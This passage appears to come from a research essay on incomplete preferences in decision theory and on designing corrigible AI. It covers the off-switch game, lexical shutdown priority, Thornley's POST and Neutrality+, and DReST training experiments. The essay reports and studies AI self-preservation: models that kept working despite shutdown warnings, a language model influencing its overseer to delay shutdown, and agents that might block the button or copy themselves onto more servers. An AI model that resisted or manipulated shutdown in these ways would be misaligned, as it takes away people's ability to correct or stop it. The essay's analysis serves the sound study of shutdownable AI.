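Thornley's policy prevents losses but can still miss gains. If the person starts with D and can swap it for B and then C, the policy allows them to keep D, because they haven't turned down anything better. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a stronger rule that excludes both sure losses and missed gains.

It builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, discards every option that is worse than another, and then any option that the agent finds exactly as good as a discarded one. The second step matters only if preferences are not transitive, so for a set of utility functions, the rule is the same as maximality.

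Petersen applies it to plans. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may follow a plan if:

- the plan is strongly maximal among the plans that are still available, and
- no other plan that passes this test was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

In the recruiter case, the person can choose among three plans at the start, which end in C, B and D. C beats D, so the rule permits only the plans that end in C or B. If the person swaps C for B, B and D both pass the first test. Of these two, only the plan to keep B was permissible at the start, so the person keeps B. If the person instead starts with D and can reach C through B, the rule excludes keeping D.

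The table shows where each rule can lead in the three examples:

| Rule | Has C; offered B, then D | Has D; offered B, then C | Has C; offered D, D⁻, B, B⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality, one swap at a time | B, C or D | B, C or D | B, B⁻ or C |
| Committee with vetoes | C | D | C |
| Gustafsson's caution | C | B or C | D |
| Thornley's policy | B or C | B, C or D | B or C |
| Petersen's rule | B or C | B or C | B or C |

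Petersen proves that an agent that knows exactly which choices are coming can reach every strongly maximal outcome and no others. A second theorem covers chance events whose probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. A version of the rule that works backward from the last choice doesn't require this condition, but it needs the second part of the rule, because working backward with Strong Maximality alone can still lead to a dominated outcome. The theorems about chance assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that its beliefs form a single probability distribution.

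The rule requires the agent to remember or reconstruct the plans available at the start. When chance is involved, the agent also has to stick to one plan. In the table of four plans, refusing A is part of a permitted plan (accept only B), and so is refusing B (accept only A), but refusing both is dominated. If an assistant faced this choice in thousands of separate conversations and refused whichever offer arrived, it could defend each refusal, but its average scores would be 50 and 40 when it could have had 55 and 50. To avoid this, it needs to follow the same permitted plan in every conversation.

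### Trammelling

Each of the three permitted plans in that table is also the best plan for some agent with a single weighted utility function. So once the agent has settled on one, someone who watches only this task can't tell that its preferences are incomplete. Petersen uses the term "trammelling" for the general worry that, as the agent makes more choices, its behavior may converge on that of an agent with complete preferences.

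In a part of the post written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows which choices may come up or can assign probabilities to them. Someone who has swapped C for B will reliably refuse D, although they have no preference between B and D. But D was never permissible, so they have lost no freedom since the start. Petersen compares this to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the water, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice was still arbitrary.

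The small-improvement test still distinguishes this agent from one with complete preferences. Even after picking B when C was available, the agent may pick C over B⁺ (B with a raise).

In a comment on the post, Wentworth objected that the agent's behavior matters, not which plans were permissible beforehand, and that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". Another commenter raised a case like the one in which the agent has D and can reach C through B. Petersen's rule makes the agent accept B every time, although it has no preference between B and D. Petersen replied that the agent may still end up with either B or C.

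Petersen is right that the rule leaves the final outcome open, but the commenter's dilemma is real. An agent in this position must either accept B or give up the chance of C, so no rule can both let the agent take every sure gain and prevent it from reliably moving between options it doesn't rank. This hardly matters for a career assistant, but it matters more if a developer wants the agent not to influence which of two unranked things happens, as in Thornley's proposal for AI systems that accept being shut down.

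### Options the agent didn't know about

Trammelling can happen when the agent is unaware of some future options, meaning it hasn't considered them at all. Suppose the person knows only about C and B and takes B, and then D comes up unexpectedly. If they treat this as a new problem, they may take D, which is worse than C, the job they gave up. Petersen therefore extends the rule to cover the old and new choices together, which excludes D. The person now reliably picks B over D because of an earlier choice, and Petersen accepts that this is a form of trammelling.

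The agent can also miss a gain, for example by keeping D because it doesn't know that B leads to C. Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences can make the same mistake, so the mistake comes from what the agent didn't know.

Petersen proves two limits on trammelling for cases without chance events. If the agent only discovers new routes to outcomes it already knew, no trammelling occurs. If it discovers new outcomes, the limit depends on how many separate groups the outcomes form. When the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same group but none in different groups, it can always choose freely among the best outcomes of the groups. In the job example, the groups are {A}, {B}, {C, D} and {N}, so the agent can always choose among A, B, C and N.

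The second limit rarely applies, because real options seldom form such groups. For example, a job that scores 5 and 35 is worse than both B and C, so it would have to share a group with each of them, but B and C cannot be in the same group. Any set of options that includes something terrible has this problem. Another of Petersen's theorems doesn't need the groups. It protects the choice among options that the agent can't compare, as long as no other option beats any of them. But almost any real job would be better with a raise, so this theorem covers very few cases.

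### When maximin abandons its own plan

Sets of probabilities cause a different problem. Someone who follows maximin has complete preferences but may choose a plan and then abandon it halfway.

This example reuses Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a marble and tells a player whether it is yellow. If it is, the player wins €1. If not, the player bets on red or blue and wins €1 if the bet is right.

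| Lowest chance of winning | Plan to bet on red | Plan to bet on blue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After learning that the marble isn't yellow | 1/3 | 0 |

Before the draw, a bet on blue has exactly a 2/3 chance of winning, because it wins with any marble that isn't red. Once the person learns that the marble isn't yellow, the bet wins only if the marble is blue. There may be no blue marbles, so a person following maximin switches to red. By the person's initial standard, the switch lowers the guaranteed chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3. Unlike swapping C for D, the switch is not a sure loss, because the person wins if the marble is red.

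In *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2011) traces such reversals to violations of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a preference between two options shouldn't depend on cases where both give the same result. Here the preference does depend on such a case. Both plans win €1 if the marble is yellow, but without that prize the person would have preferred red from the start.

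Siniscalchi studies a response called consistent planning, in which people predict their later choices and pick the best plan they will carry out. It requires no commitment, but the person in the example knows they will bet on red, so they can guarantee only a 1/3 chance of winning. If they value money linearly, they would pay up to 33 cents not to hear whether the marble is yellow.

Someone who follows resolute choice makes a plan and sticks to it, so they bet on blue and keep the guaranteed 2/3. To do this, they have to remember the plan and act against their current preference for red. Refusing to swap B for D never required acting against a preference, because the person had none between those jobs. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against the preference one has at the time. The infra-Bayesian offset avoids this conflict, but the agent has to keep track of what it would have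 earned if the marble had been yellow.

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed requiring the set of probabilities to contain every combination of one member's probabilities for what the person will learn and another member's probabilities for what follows. In the urn example, one member has all 60 unknown marbles blue, so yellow has a probability of 0. Another has all 60 yellow, so a marble that isn't yellow must be red. Combining the two makes red certain from the start. The lowest chance of winning with blue therefore falls from 2/3 to 0, and the person plans to bet on red and does so. They need neither memory nor commitment to follow the plan, but their beliefs no longer include the fact that exactly a third of the marbles are red.

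The restriction depends on what the person expects to learn. If they expected to hear whether the marble was red, the original set would already meet the condition. Hill (2013) argues that such restrictions are justified because consistency should concern the situations people actually plan for, not those a theorist picks. To use such restrictions, a developer would have to know in advance what the assistant will learn and in what order.

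The restriction can also make an assistant more cautious from the start. In the earlier example of the form with missing labels, the assistant took A unless it looked at the form. If it expected to see the form, the probability of u1 would already range from 0.1 to 0.9 across the restricted set, and an assistant using maximin would choose to do nothing, whatever the form showed.

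## Deferring to humans and accepting shutdown

Developers need to be able to stop or correct an AI system that is doing the wrong thing. An agent that takes its one reward function to be right has a reason to resist, because shutdown usually reduces the reward it gets. Researchers have proposed removing that reason by leaving the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it treats an attempt to stop it as evidence about their wishes. They have also proposed giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it doesn't rank an early shutdown against a late one.

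### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017. In the game, a robot can take an action at once, do nothing, or defer to a human, who either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off. The robot's only aim is to get what the human values, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the assistant in the job example could accept the post abroad (A) on the person's behalf. The person has definite values, either u1 or u2, and the assistant assigns u1 probability p. A is worth 100 under u1 and 10 under u2, while doing nothing (N) is worth 42 under both. Accepting the post without asking has an expected value of 10 + 90p. If the assistant defers, a person who never errs approves A when u1 is right and refuses it when u2 is right, for an expected value of 100p + 42(1 − p). Deferring is therefore better by 32(1 − p), the probability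 that u2 is right times the 32 points gained by refusing A.

People also make mistakes, and each mistake makes deferring less attractive:

| Probability of u1 | Accept without asking | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 71 | 66.5 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 91 | 94.2 | 88.7 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 93.6 | 0.6% |
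| 1 | 100 | 100 | 94.2 | 0% |

The assistant defers less as it becomes more certain, and its deference declines sooner if the person often makes mistakes. This is good for the person when the assistant's confidence is justified. The danger is that the assistant may be confident and wrong, because that is when people most need the off switch.

Ryan Carey showed in 2018 how programming errors can cause this. Suppose the developers left u2 out of the set, so the assistant starts with p = 1. When somebody who holds u2 reaches for the switch, the assistant must treat this as a mistake, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 1. The philosopher Sven Neth adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that an agent may not value learning what the human wants, or may doubt that deferring would reveal it. The maximin assistant described earlier is one such case, since it did better by not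 looking at the form with missing labels.

### Learning from choices before deferring

Benavoli and colleagues changed the game so that the robot has to learn the person's values from data. The person first sends the robot a list of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to form a probability distribution over utility functions, then takes a new action, keeps the status quo or defers to the person. If it defers, the person compares the new action with the status quo, judging each with some random error.

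Let d be the robot's estimate of how much better the new action is than the status quo, s the standard deviation of that estimate, and σ the standard deviation of the person's error for each option. Their formulas then imply that deferring improves on the status quo by

d · Φ(d/T) + (s²/T) · φ(d/T), where T = √(s² + 2σ²)

Φ is the normal probability used earlier, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Acting at once improves on the status quo by d. With d = 1 and σ = 1, deferring is worth 1.26 when s is 2, 0.91 when s is 1, and 0.76 when s is 0, so the robot defers only when s is 2.

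Benavoli and colleagues prove the general pattern:

- **The person never errs:** deferring is at least as good as either alternative. The person always picks the better option, and the average of the larger of two values is never less than the larger of their averages.
- **The person errs and the robot is certain:** deferring is never best, because it gives a random mixture of two options whose values the robot already knows.
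- **The person errs and the robot is uncertain:** the answer depends on the numbers, as in the calculation above.

They conclude that a robot will stay under the supervision of a fallible person only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't enough, as the case with s = 1 shows. More data also reduces s without making the person less prone to error.

They then simulated 1,000 cases, each with a randomly drawn utility function and 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only the single most probable utility function never deferred, as the theorem guarantees. Robots that used one of three approximations to the full distribution sometimes deferred, and the three differed little, which suggests that even an approximation that takes little compute preserves most of the benefit. Benavoli and colleagues take these results as a reason not to rely on a neural network that gives only a point estimate.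 A reward-model ensemble would give a spread of estimates, but if its members shared an error, s would be too small and the robot would act alone when it should defer.

If every message slightly lowers the payoff, a robot that is certain of a person's preferences never defers to them, even if they make no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who want to keep their supervisory role not to penalize the robot for asking.

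In another version of the game, a person who can't tell two options apart says so instead of choosing at random. The payoff from deferring is then a pair of values, each reduced by a small penalty for the imprecise answer. For example, C and D score 50 and 45 under u1. With a threshold of 6 and a penalty of 2, deferring gives the pair 48 and 43, so a robot that knows the scores does better by picking C itself. An uncertain robot needs a rule for comparing a pair with a single number. A pessimistic rule that uses the lower value makes the robot defer less often than a rule that uses the higher one, so pessimism leads to less human oversight here.

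### When the person has several utility functions

Benavoli and colleagues' lemma showed that a person who is torn but forced to choose looks noisy, and a robot that is certain of the person's preferences never defers to a noisy person. They therefore let the person keep several utility functions and approve a new action only if it is better under all of them. The robot compares its three options in the same way. They state that deferring to a person who makes no errors is then never dominated, and that this resolves the problem.

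However, the robot won't necessarily defer just because deferring is never dominated. Suppose the robot knows that the person is torn between u1 and u2, and it can accept A, keep N or defer. The person would refuse A because it is worse than N under u2, so deferring also leads to N. None of the three options dominates another, so the robot may defer, but it may also accept A without asking, even though it knows the person would refuse. Benavoli and colleagues write that in such cases the robot remains undecided and takes no action. Dominance doesn't imply this extra rule, which is similar to Bewley's rule about the status quo.

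The claim itself is false for an uncertain robot. Suppose refusing a new job scores 42 under both utility functions, while accepting it scores either 52 and 41 or 41 and 52, with equal probability. A torn person who learns the details refuses in both cases, because one score is always below 42, so deferring gives 42 under both functions. Accepting without asking has an expected score of 46.5 under both, so it dominates deferring. The proof fails because it applies the inequality about averages to each utility function separately. This would work if the person always got the larger value under each function, but someone who refuses this job gets the smaller value under one of them.

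The conflict arises because the person would accept the job as a gamble but refuse it once they knew the outcome. A robot could avoid this by asking before anyone knows the details. It would have to be built to ask, since dominance gives it no reason to prefer asking to acting.

### Absolute priority for shutdown

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose a ranking with two layers. They want a robot that shuts down when, and only when, it is told to. They also want its preferences about tasks to be independent of its preferences about shutdown, which makes its utility the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. A fixed shutdown term can't work, because it favors either staying on or shutting down regardless of what the person says. The robot therefore needs a bonus for doing whichever the person has asked for.

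No finite bonus for obedience is always large enough. If obeying is worth 100 points and the robot can complete tasks worth 10 points each by staying on, it scores higher by disobeying once there are 11 tasks. With an infinite bonus, every obedient option has infinite value, so the robot can't tell a good task from a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues solve this with lexical priority. The robot first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties.

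This ranking violates the continuity axiom from the theory of incomplete preferences, so no set of ordinary utility functions can represent it. Absolute priorities also work badly under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because every trip could kill someone. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot.

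But in practice, a robot can only make obedience more or less probable. If going to the kitchen for coffee slightly raises the chance that it misses a shutdown signal, lexical priority rules out the trip, however valuable the coffee is. Developers could tell the robot to ignore tiny differences in probability, but they would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience a task is worth, the trade-off that lexical priority was supposed to remove.

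Learning the two layers from people's choices is also hard. If the data don't record which instruction the person gave, the robot learns to favor whichever option people preferred more often, shutting down or staying on. Benavoli and colleagues would rather build the shutdown layer in by hand, but they leave the implementation to future work.

Their model also takes the instruction as given. A robot that obeys an order to continue does as well in the first layer as one that obeys an order to stop. If the robot could influence which order it received, it would choose based on the value of its tasks, and it would often have a reason to keep the person from ordering a shutdown.

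### Why complete preferences make shutdown difficult

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) aims for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley had earlier proved a theorem about an agent that can leave the button alone, press it, or make the pressing less likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out the theorem's six assumptions, including that the agent predicts its own later choices and that it cares only about what will happen, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under all six assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

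A useful agent with complete preferences will nearly always have one of these preferences. Thornley's earlier post *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves a simple version, in which a trajectory is a possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown. To be useful, the agent must prefer some long trajectory to another of the same length. If its preferences are complete and it has no preference between the better long trajectory and a short one, it ranks those two as exactly equal, so it prefers the short trajectory to the worse long one. The agent must therefore have a preference between each short trajectory and at least one of the two long ones.

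### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's solution is to give up completeness. The agent should rank many pairs of same-length trajectories, but no pairs of different-length trajectories. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It resembles Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' suggestion that an AI system's preferences should be complete only within a context.

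A set of utility functions can represent POST. The set contains one function and every version of it that adds a bonus or penalty that depends only on trajectory length. All the functions rank trajectories of the same length the same way. For any two trajectories of different lengths, some functions rank one higher and some rank the other higher, however good or bad either one is. In the job example, by contrast, a large enough raise would create a preference between the jobs.

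The agent's preferences over same-length trajectories can be misaligned. Thornley's example is an agent that only wants more paperclips. It will try to make as many as it can before shutdown, but POST is supposed to keep it from delaying shutdown to make more. Thornley therefore describes the proposal as a third line of defense, in case developers fail to make agents do what people want or to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

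Real actions seldom lead to a known length. They change the probabilities of different lengths, so Thornley needs further conditions. One is that an agent with no preference between two options won't pay to shift probability from one to the other. Together with POST, the conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. Write u(X | l) for the expected utility of option X if shutdown comes after length l. When X and Y give some probability to the same finite set of lengths, the agent picks X over Y if

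Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), summing over the lengths l

Neutrality+ adds up the utilities for the different trajectory lengths without weighting them by probability. In an example from *The Shutdown Problem*, the agent loses 1 unit of utility at the start if it blocks the shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, it gets 1 unit in total with an early shutdown and 3 with a late one. If it blocks the button, it gets 0 and 2. Suppose an early shutdown has a probability of 90% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it blocks the button. The expected utility is then 1.2 for leaving the button alone and 1.8 for blocking it, so an ordinary agent blocks it. Under Neutrality+, the sums are 4 and 2, so the agent leaves the button alone.

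Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they die. The agent wouldn't constantly choose at random, because nearly every real action leaves some chance of every trajectory length, so it can use Neutrality+ to rank its options. Thornley notes that the agent's preferences are complete in deployment, and answers the money-pump objection by having the agent stick to its plans, although trammelling remains a concern.

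However, the rule only deters resistance that has some downside for the agent. If blocking the button had none, the sums would be equal and the agent would have no reason to either block it or leave it alone. Thornley answers that people can ensure interfering always has at least a slight downside. But some ways of resisting shutdown might benefit the agent at every length. An agent that copied itself to more servers might get more done whether shutdown came early or late, and Neutrality+ would then favor copying.

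### Training an agent to choose lengths at random

Thornley defines preferences by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. To satisfy POST, an agent must therefore learn to choose randomly between trajectory lengths and then do as well as it can within the length it chose. Ordinary training doesn't teach this, because when an agent can see everything relevant to its reward, some policy without randomness is always optimal.

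The Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) lowers an agent's reward for repeating a length and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices. In Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, an agent plays the same small game several times in a row. On run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at its chosen length. Collecting everything on a short run therefore earns as much as collecting everything on a long one, apart from the discount.

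Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the same length in each of its first four runs. Choosing it again on the fifth run multiplies the agent's reward by 0.81, while switching to the other length multiplies it by 1.23. The agent can't remember its choices, so it can't alternate on purpose. If it always collects the best coins, sticking to one length earns about 15.9 over 32 runs, while picking a length at random with equal odds each time earns about 32.7 on average. An earlier paper proved that, with more than one run, every policy with the highest expected reward chooses completely at random between lengths and collects as much as possible within each.

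### Results in small games

Cullen and colleagues tested the method on grids of up to 5 × 5 squares, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. They trained agents on 976 grids with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with different designs. They also fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice descriptions of similar situations. For example, the model could choose to collect a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, or to press it and collect a coin worth 4.

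Usefulness in the table is the average share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice between lengths, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths with equal probability. The default agents received the ordinary value of each coin as their reward.

| Agent | Usefulness, default | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, default | Neutrality, DReST |
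|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.96 |

A neutrality of 0.75 means that an agent choosing between two options picks one of them about 21% of the time, since neutrality is measured as entropy. DReST agents were also more useful than default agents on the test grids, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. With PPO, the default agents did better on the training grids (0.95 against 0.89), so acting randomly probably kept the DReST agents from memorizing those grids.

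A further test used 100 prompts in which the language model could influence a human overseer to delay its shutdown. In the published example, leaving the overseer alone gives a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late one with 46. Influencing the overseer gives a 25% chance of an early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75% chance of a late one with 30. Influencing the overseer has a slightly higher expected value, 24.5 coins against 23.5. The default model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time.

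That is a large drop, but an agent that followed Neutrality+ would never choose to influence the overseer, since the sums are 67 for leaving them alone and 38 for influencing them. A model that had learned to pick at random between two plausible answers would be expected to produce a rate close to the observed 47%. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had become unwilling to give something up for a later shutdown. Cullen and colleagues plan to test directly whether agents trained for POST also follow Neutrality+.

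### Does random choice show a lack of preference?

Cullen and colleagues give three reasons for their behavioral definition. First, some choices have no status quo, so "keeps what it has" can't always define a lack of preference. Second, if a person picks A over B 70% of the time, it seems natural to think they have no preference, since otherwise they would be choosing the worse option 30% of the time. Third, and most important in their view, an agent that lacks a preference in this sense won't give anything up to shift probability between the options, given a plausible further condition. This unwillingness is supposed to keep the agent from resisting shutdown.

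Their second reason is weaker than it looks, because people in the earlier experiments may have mixed for other reasons. DReST rewards mixing, so a trained agent may mix because it has learned that this earns more reward. Such an agent might want to find out which trajectory lengths it chose before, and might even give something up to do so.

The language model's choices pass a version of the small-improvement test. The two coins' values varied from prompt to prompt, yet over the 1,000 test prompts the model chose the long trajectory 436 times and the short one 564 times, and always took the better coin for that length. If it had been exactly indifferent between the lengths in one case, a more valuable coin in another should have made it prefer that coin's trajectory. But for shutdown, it matters more whether the agent would give something up to change the trajectory's length, and the overseer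 test is the only evidence on that so far.

The model's explanations don't help here. In the published samples, it sometimes said pressing the button was best because the coin was worth more, and sometimes said not pressing it was best because pressing would waste an opportunity. It didn't mention choosing at random in any of these explanations.

### Is the loss in performance worth it?

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score overstates how useful the proposal's agents are, because it compares each agent only with others that ran for the same length of time. In the example with coins worth 2 and 4, the default model always gets 4, while a model that chooses the long trajectory 44% of the time averages about 2.9. If the second coin were worth 100, the default model would get 100 and the other would average about 45, yet both would still score 1.0 for usefulness. Thorstad calls this difference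 a safety tax and points out that it has no upper limit.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They argue that agents following Neutrality+ would behave like ordinary agents that can't affect their shutdown, and could still do a lot of good work, but they haven't tested this. A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem* tentatively guessed that any absolute constraint of this kind would be "crippling".

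Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary. A dog that wants to eat something disgusting may still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running but also prefer to stop when asked, either because the request is evidence of danger or because the agent cares about what people want. Thornley's theorem excludes the second reason by assuming that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. But Thornley designed the proposal for agents that are confident and wrong, or that don't care what people want. The first reason, which is the same as in the off-switch game, fails for an agent that is confident and wrong, and neither reason applies to an agent that doesn't care what people want.

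Experiments on shutdown resistance give some support to each side. As Thorstad recounts, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of math problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) still answered later problems in 88–95% of runs. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three models stopped resisting completely when told exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. But Benavoli and colleagues note that most models became more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority over user messages.

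None of the DReST experiments involved an agent that could seriously resist shutdown. The grids were tiny, and the language model was given a list of options with the coins for each. The method also needs agents that can't find out what they did on earlier runs, which may be hard to guarantee if they can read files and logs. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instill than obedience, because developers can easily observe how long an agent ran and so reward it accurately. Cullen and colleagues suggest testing this hypothesis and running trials on agents that use computers and browse the web.

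## Reporting uncertainty about values

An assistant that defers to a person has to give them something to decide with. If it represents their values as a set of utility functions, it can describe the options in several ways. The table compares A (the post abroad) with N (doing nothing) when the weight w on career can be anything from 0 to 1:

| Form of report | A | N |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 55 | 42 |
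| Range of scores | 10 to 100 | 42 |
| Permitted under maximality | yes | yes |
| Permitted under E-admissibility | yes | no |
| Largest regret | 80 | 58 |
| What the ranking turns on | better for career, ahead of N if w is above 0.36 | better for family, ahead of A if w is below 0.36 |

Someone who sees only the averages will think A is 13 points better. The range shows that A could also be 32 points worse, and the last row shows when that would happen. The largest regret is the most someone could lose by choosing wrongly. Lazzati and Metelli use its lowest achievable value, which they call "uninformativeness", to grade feedback.

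Reporting a separate range for each option can still mislead. For example, the ranges for C and D overlap, although C is always better. The assistant can avoid this by reporting the range of the difference between two options. C scores 5 to 10 points higher than D, whereas A's score minus N's ranges from −32 to 58.

Rescaling one utility function changes most of these numbers. Doubling u2, for example, moves the switching point from 0.36 to 0.52. The list of options permitted under maximality stays the same, and so does the statement that A is better for career and worse for family, so these are the safest things to report for a person who is torn.

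Developers often want a single number for uncertainty, but *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) points out that a credal set doesn't determine one. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) propose measures that compare lower and upper probabilities. One is the largest gap between the two for any event. It is 0 if w is exactly 0.5 and 1 if w could be anything, a difference that reporting only "50%" would hide. But the gap is 0.3 both when w lies between 0 and 0.3 and when it lies between 0.35 and 0.65. In the lower range, B is the best job at every weight, while in the higher range, either A or B could be best. So the gap alone doesn't show whether the choice is settled. Chau and colleagues tested their measures on classification, not on values.

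### Four reasons for a wide range

A range can be wide because people's answers are noisy, because there are too few of them, because the person can't compare the options, or because people disagree. Each calls for a different report:

| Source | One person sees the same pair twice | Different people see the pair | More comparisons | Truthful report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | picks often differ | similar mix of picks | range narrows | "You seem to lean toward A" |
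| Too little data | picks match | picks match | range narrows | "I don't know yet which you prefer" |
| Incomparability | picks may differ | picks may differ | range stays wide | "You don't seem to rank these" |
| Disagreement | picks match | picks differ | range stays wide | "People are divided" |

Asking each annotator the same question twice distinguishes disagreement between annotators from noise in their answers. Suppose 60% of all picks favor A over B. If every annotator picks A with 60% probability, independently each time, an annotator's two picks match 52% of the time. If instead 60% of annotators firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, each annotator's two picks always match.

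Repeating a question doesn't distinguish noise from incomparability, because a torn person may also switch answers. Adding the raise from the earlier four-question test does. Under Benavoli and colleagues' formula, the torn person in the job example picks A over B 62% of the time. Adding the 3-point raise to A increases this only to 68%, and adding it to B instead means they pick B 45% of the time. Suppose someone with a single utility function and noisy judgment also picks A 62% of the time, and picks a job with the raise over the same job without it 95% of the time. This person would pick A with the raise over B 97% of the time, and B with the raise over A 93% of the time. A torn person whose weights never vary answers consistently, but the raise still won't reverse their choice.

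The variance of a reward-model ensemble can't replace these measurements, because it mostly reflects too little data and misses errors that the members share. With enough comparisons, the variance almost disappears even if annotators split 60–40, whatever the reason for the split. A range that widens after new evidence doesn't prove that the data are bad, since a set of probabilities can also widen when it is updated on good data, an effect called dilation.

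A second-order distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible probability, looks more promising because it can represent both a known probability of 60% and an unknown probability. But Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that there seems to be no loss function that rewards a learner for reporting such a distribution honestly. Suppose one forecaster is sure that each pick has a 60% chance of being A, while another thinks there is a 60% chance that everyone picks A and a 40% chance that everyone picks B. Both give the next pick a 60% chance of being A. The loss depends only on the report and the pick, so both forecasters expect the same loss from any report. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, and no loss can make each of them prefer to report their own belief.

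Two picks for the same pair would distinguish the forecasters, since one expects the picks to match 52% of the time and the other expects them always to match. Developers can also train a network to copy a second-order distribution that they supply, but the network's reports are then only as good as that distribution. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) explains that this training objective differs from the kind Bengs and colleagues studied.

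### Separating what the model lacks from what people dispute

Another approach is to train a separate output to predict how much annotators disagree. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a text classifier that first rates features such as "the service was good" and then predicts a label from these ratings. Five small sub-networks rate each feature, and their lowest and highest ratings form a range. The variance among the five represents what the model hasn't learned, while the separate output represents ambiguity in the text.

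They tested the classifier on subjective labels, including sentiment, emotion and toxicity, which are closer to value judgments than factual questions are. On restaurant reviews, the ambiguity output of the version built on the small language model DistilBERT correlated at 0.74 with how often annotators answered "unknown", compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. The output had been trained on annotators' answers of this kind, and an annotator may choose "unknown" because a review doesn't mention the noise level, so the result is less impressive than the figure suggests. The variance among the sub-networks correlated at only 0.25 with errors, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary ensemble. On emotion labels, both correlations were below 0.2.

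Mukherjee and colleagues suggest acting automatically when both kinds of uncertainty are low, collecting data when the sub-networks disagree, sending ambiguous texts to a person, and abstaining when both kinds are high. This is more useful than one confidence score, but the ambiguity output doesn't distinguish annotators who are torn from annotators who firmly disagree with each other. A single reviewer also can't settle a disagreement among the public, because the review adds only one more opinion.

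The same limit applies to the method that Hahami and colleagues describe, which sends answers with uncertain reward scores to a stronger language model. Those scores rate the quality of answers, so the method does deal with value judgments. The stronger model can help if the reward model has seen too few examples of some kind of answer. But if the range of scores is wide because two groups want different things, the stronger model's verdict removes the disagreement from the training signal without resolving it.

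### Committing only when one answer remains

A language model can also report a list of answers. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, August 2026) describes a system in which five adapters, trained with different settings and resampled data, share one language model. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that any adapter gives it. The system eliminates answers by applying interval dominance to these probabilities instead of to utilities. If one answer remains, the system commits to it. Otherwise, it returns all the remaining answers.

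For open-ended questions, the model writes out possible answers and groups those that all the adapters judge to have the same meaning. It raises every upper bound by the total probability of the answers it didn't write out, so a less complete search gives more cautious estimates.

As with C and D, the ranges can overlap even when the adapters agree about which answer is best. If one adapter assigns 40% to the first answer and 25% to the second, and another assigns them 50% and 45%, both rank the first answer higher. The model still doesn't settle on it, because the first answer's lowest value (40%) is below the second's highest (45%). Maximality would select the first answer.

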